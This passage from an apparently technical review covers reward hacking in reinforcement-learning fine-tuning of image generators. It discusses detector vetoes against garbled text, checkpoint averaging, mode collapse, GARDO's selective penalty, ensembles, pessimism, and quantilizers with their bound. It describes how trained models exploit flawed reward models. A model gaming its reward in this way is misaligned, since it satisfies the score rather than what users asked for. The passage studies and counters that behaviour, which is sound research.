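Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring exploits, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism in images meant to have another style. They trained a second model with detectors for both. When a relevant detector finds a problem, it cancels any positive preference score but leaves a negative score unchanged, and images that pass get no bonus.

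This one-sided veto gave a win rate of 0.635, compared with 0.526 for a version that added a bonus for passing. Suppose a garbled image has a preference score of 2.5 and a clean one has 0.5. A bonus of 1 raises the clean image only to 1.5, which is still below 2.5. The veto lowers the garbled image to 0, so the clean one scores higher. The veto also leaves a dull but clean image at −0.3, whereas the bonus would raise it to 0.7 and reward the model for satisfying the detectors even when the image is poor.

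The veto did not raise the overall win rate, since the model trained without it scored 0.642. However, the two models often failed on different prompts. The first clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the second on 234, with only 92 in common. The final model averages their weight changes equally and has a win rate of 0.660. Averaging two checkpoints from the second run gave only 0.644, so most of the gain came from combining different rewards. The averaged model does not exactly solve either training objective, so it has no simple target distribution.

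In blind votes on the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1202, with margins of error of 13 to 14 points. A 69-point difference corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons, which is less than the 66 percent win rate with Gemini as the judge and slightly more than the 57 percent with a second AI judge, GPT-5.4. Ideogram 4, a stronger base model, improved less. Training it on the Arena reward alone gave a win rate of 26.6 percent. The recipe without the veto or averaging, but with an added reward for accurate text, gave a win rate of 55.3 percent and raised its Elo rating from 1204 to 1224.

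Training the reward model on more votes also helped, though slowly. The results below are from the same training, without the veto or averaging, using reward models trained on different numbers of votes.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate over FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

Each result comes from one training run, and the win rates have margins of error of about 0.025. The slow growth is consistent with the formula of Aouad and colleagues. But even the largest set of votes reached 0.642 only with the two checklist rewards.

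### Loss of variety as reward hacking

Even a correct reward can reduce variety at a low temperature, so a loss of variety is not always reward hacking. It is hacking when the user asks for something specific and the model produces its usual high-scoring image instead. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and lighting.

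The table compares several methods of training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Lower is better for face similarity, and higher is better for style coverage and lighting variety.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Lighting variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
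| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest reward and the least variety. D²-Align, the paper's own method, increased reward less than Flow-GRPO did, but it had slightly more variety than the base model.

D²-Align changes the reward before training the generator. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 overrates glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. They learn a vector b that shifts every prompt's text embedding in the same direction, rather than choosing such words by hand. They first train b to raise the average score of the generator's images, keeping the generator fixed. They then freeze b and train the generator on the altered reward.

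This step uses no human judgments, so it isn't clear why a shift that raises scores should cancel the bias instead of strengthening it. The results support the method better than its explanation does, since the learned shift outperformed hand-picked words and people preferred the resulting images.

### Penalising only suspicious samples

A KL penalty also restrains samples that the reward model scores correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to suspicious samples. For each image, it calculates the share of the rest of the batch that the image scores higher than under the training reward, then subtracts the average of the same shares under ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Only the images with the largest differences, about 10 percent of the batch, receive the penalty.

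GARDO also periodically resets the reference model to the current model, so that the penalty does not hold training back. To preserve variety, it multiplies each above-average image's advantage by how different the image is from its nearest neighbour among images for the same prompt. It does not adjust below-average images this way, so poor images are not rewarded for being unusual.

These are results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval.

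| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety adjustment | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as training without a penalty did, and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3 score. The ordinary penalty gave a higher HPSv3 score but slowed learning. *Flow-GRPO* still reached 0.95 with an ordinary penalty, so part of GARDO's advantage is speed.

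The gate works only if the two other scorers disagree with the training reward when it is wrong. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in most pairs, so it could miss many artefacts. Resetting the reference model also removes any fixed limit on divergence from the original generator, which can become large after enough resets even if each stage stays close to the previous one.

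### What each remedy assumes

**A larger β** helps only if the worst errors are rare under the base model, and it gives no protection against heavy-tailed error. In the five-image example, raising β from 0.5 to 1.3 removes most of the garbled images, but raising it further also gives up useful improvement. Finding the right value requires human judgments or another independent measure, because the reward keeps rising as β falls.

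**An ensemble** assumes that reward models make different mistakes. If k models have errors of equal variance and correlation c, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by

c + (1 − c)/k.

With c = 0.5, four models reduce the variance by 37.5 percent, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. Using the lowest score instead of the average can reject a flawed image when only one model detects the flaw, but it may also reject a good image that one model scores too low. Models trained on similar votes or built on the same backbone may share many errors, so a detector for a known weakness may help more than another general preference scorer.

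**Pessimism** subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score. If the garbled image has a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 5, subtracting twice the uncertainty brings it to 0. This assumes that the estimated uncertainty is high wherever the reward model is badly wrong. Where the estimate is low, a wrong score gets little correction, and an excellent image may lose much of its score because it is unusual.

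A **quantilizer** limits the damage from a wrong reward model without estimating the error. For a generator, it ranks the base model's samples by reward and picks at random from the top share α, such as the best 10 percent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to choosing whatever scores highest. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the risk of maximizing with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

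Let Q be the resulting distribution and cost(x) any harm that is never negative, whether or not the reward model detects it. Selection from the top share α can make a sample at most 1/α times as likely, so

Q(x) ≤ p_base(x)/α.

Multiplying both sides by cost(x) and summing over all samples gives

average cost under Q ≤ (average cost under the base model)/α.

If one base image in 10,000 has a certain defect, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's images will have it when α is 10 percent, even if the reward model gives that defect the highest possible score. In the five-image example, the garbled image appears 0.1 percent of the time and average quality is 2.50, compared with 1.38 for the reweighted distribution at its best temperature. The quantilizer has the highest average reward of all distributions that make no sample more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the base model. Best-of-n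 satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/α, which is why it was robust in the example. The exponential factor in the reweighted distribution has no such limit unless the range of rewards is limited.

The bound is useful only if the base model rarely causes harm. If 5 percent of its images are unsafe, sampling from the top 10 percent guarantees only that at most half of the selected images are unsafe. The bound limits the average harm per image, so total harm can grow with the number of images. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method is most useful when some actions are fairly common under the base distribution and much better than its average action. If the images people want are one in a million, sampling with an α large enough to keep the bound useful will seldom produce them.
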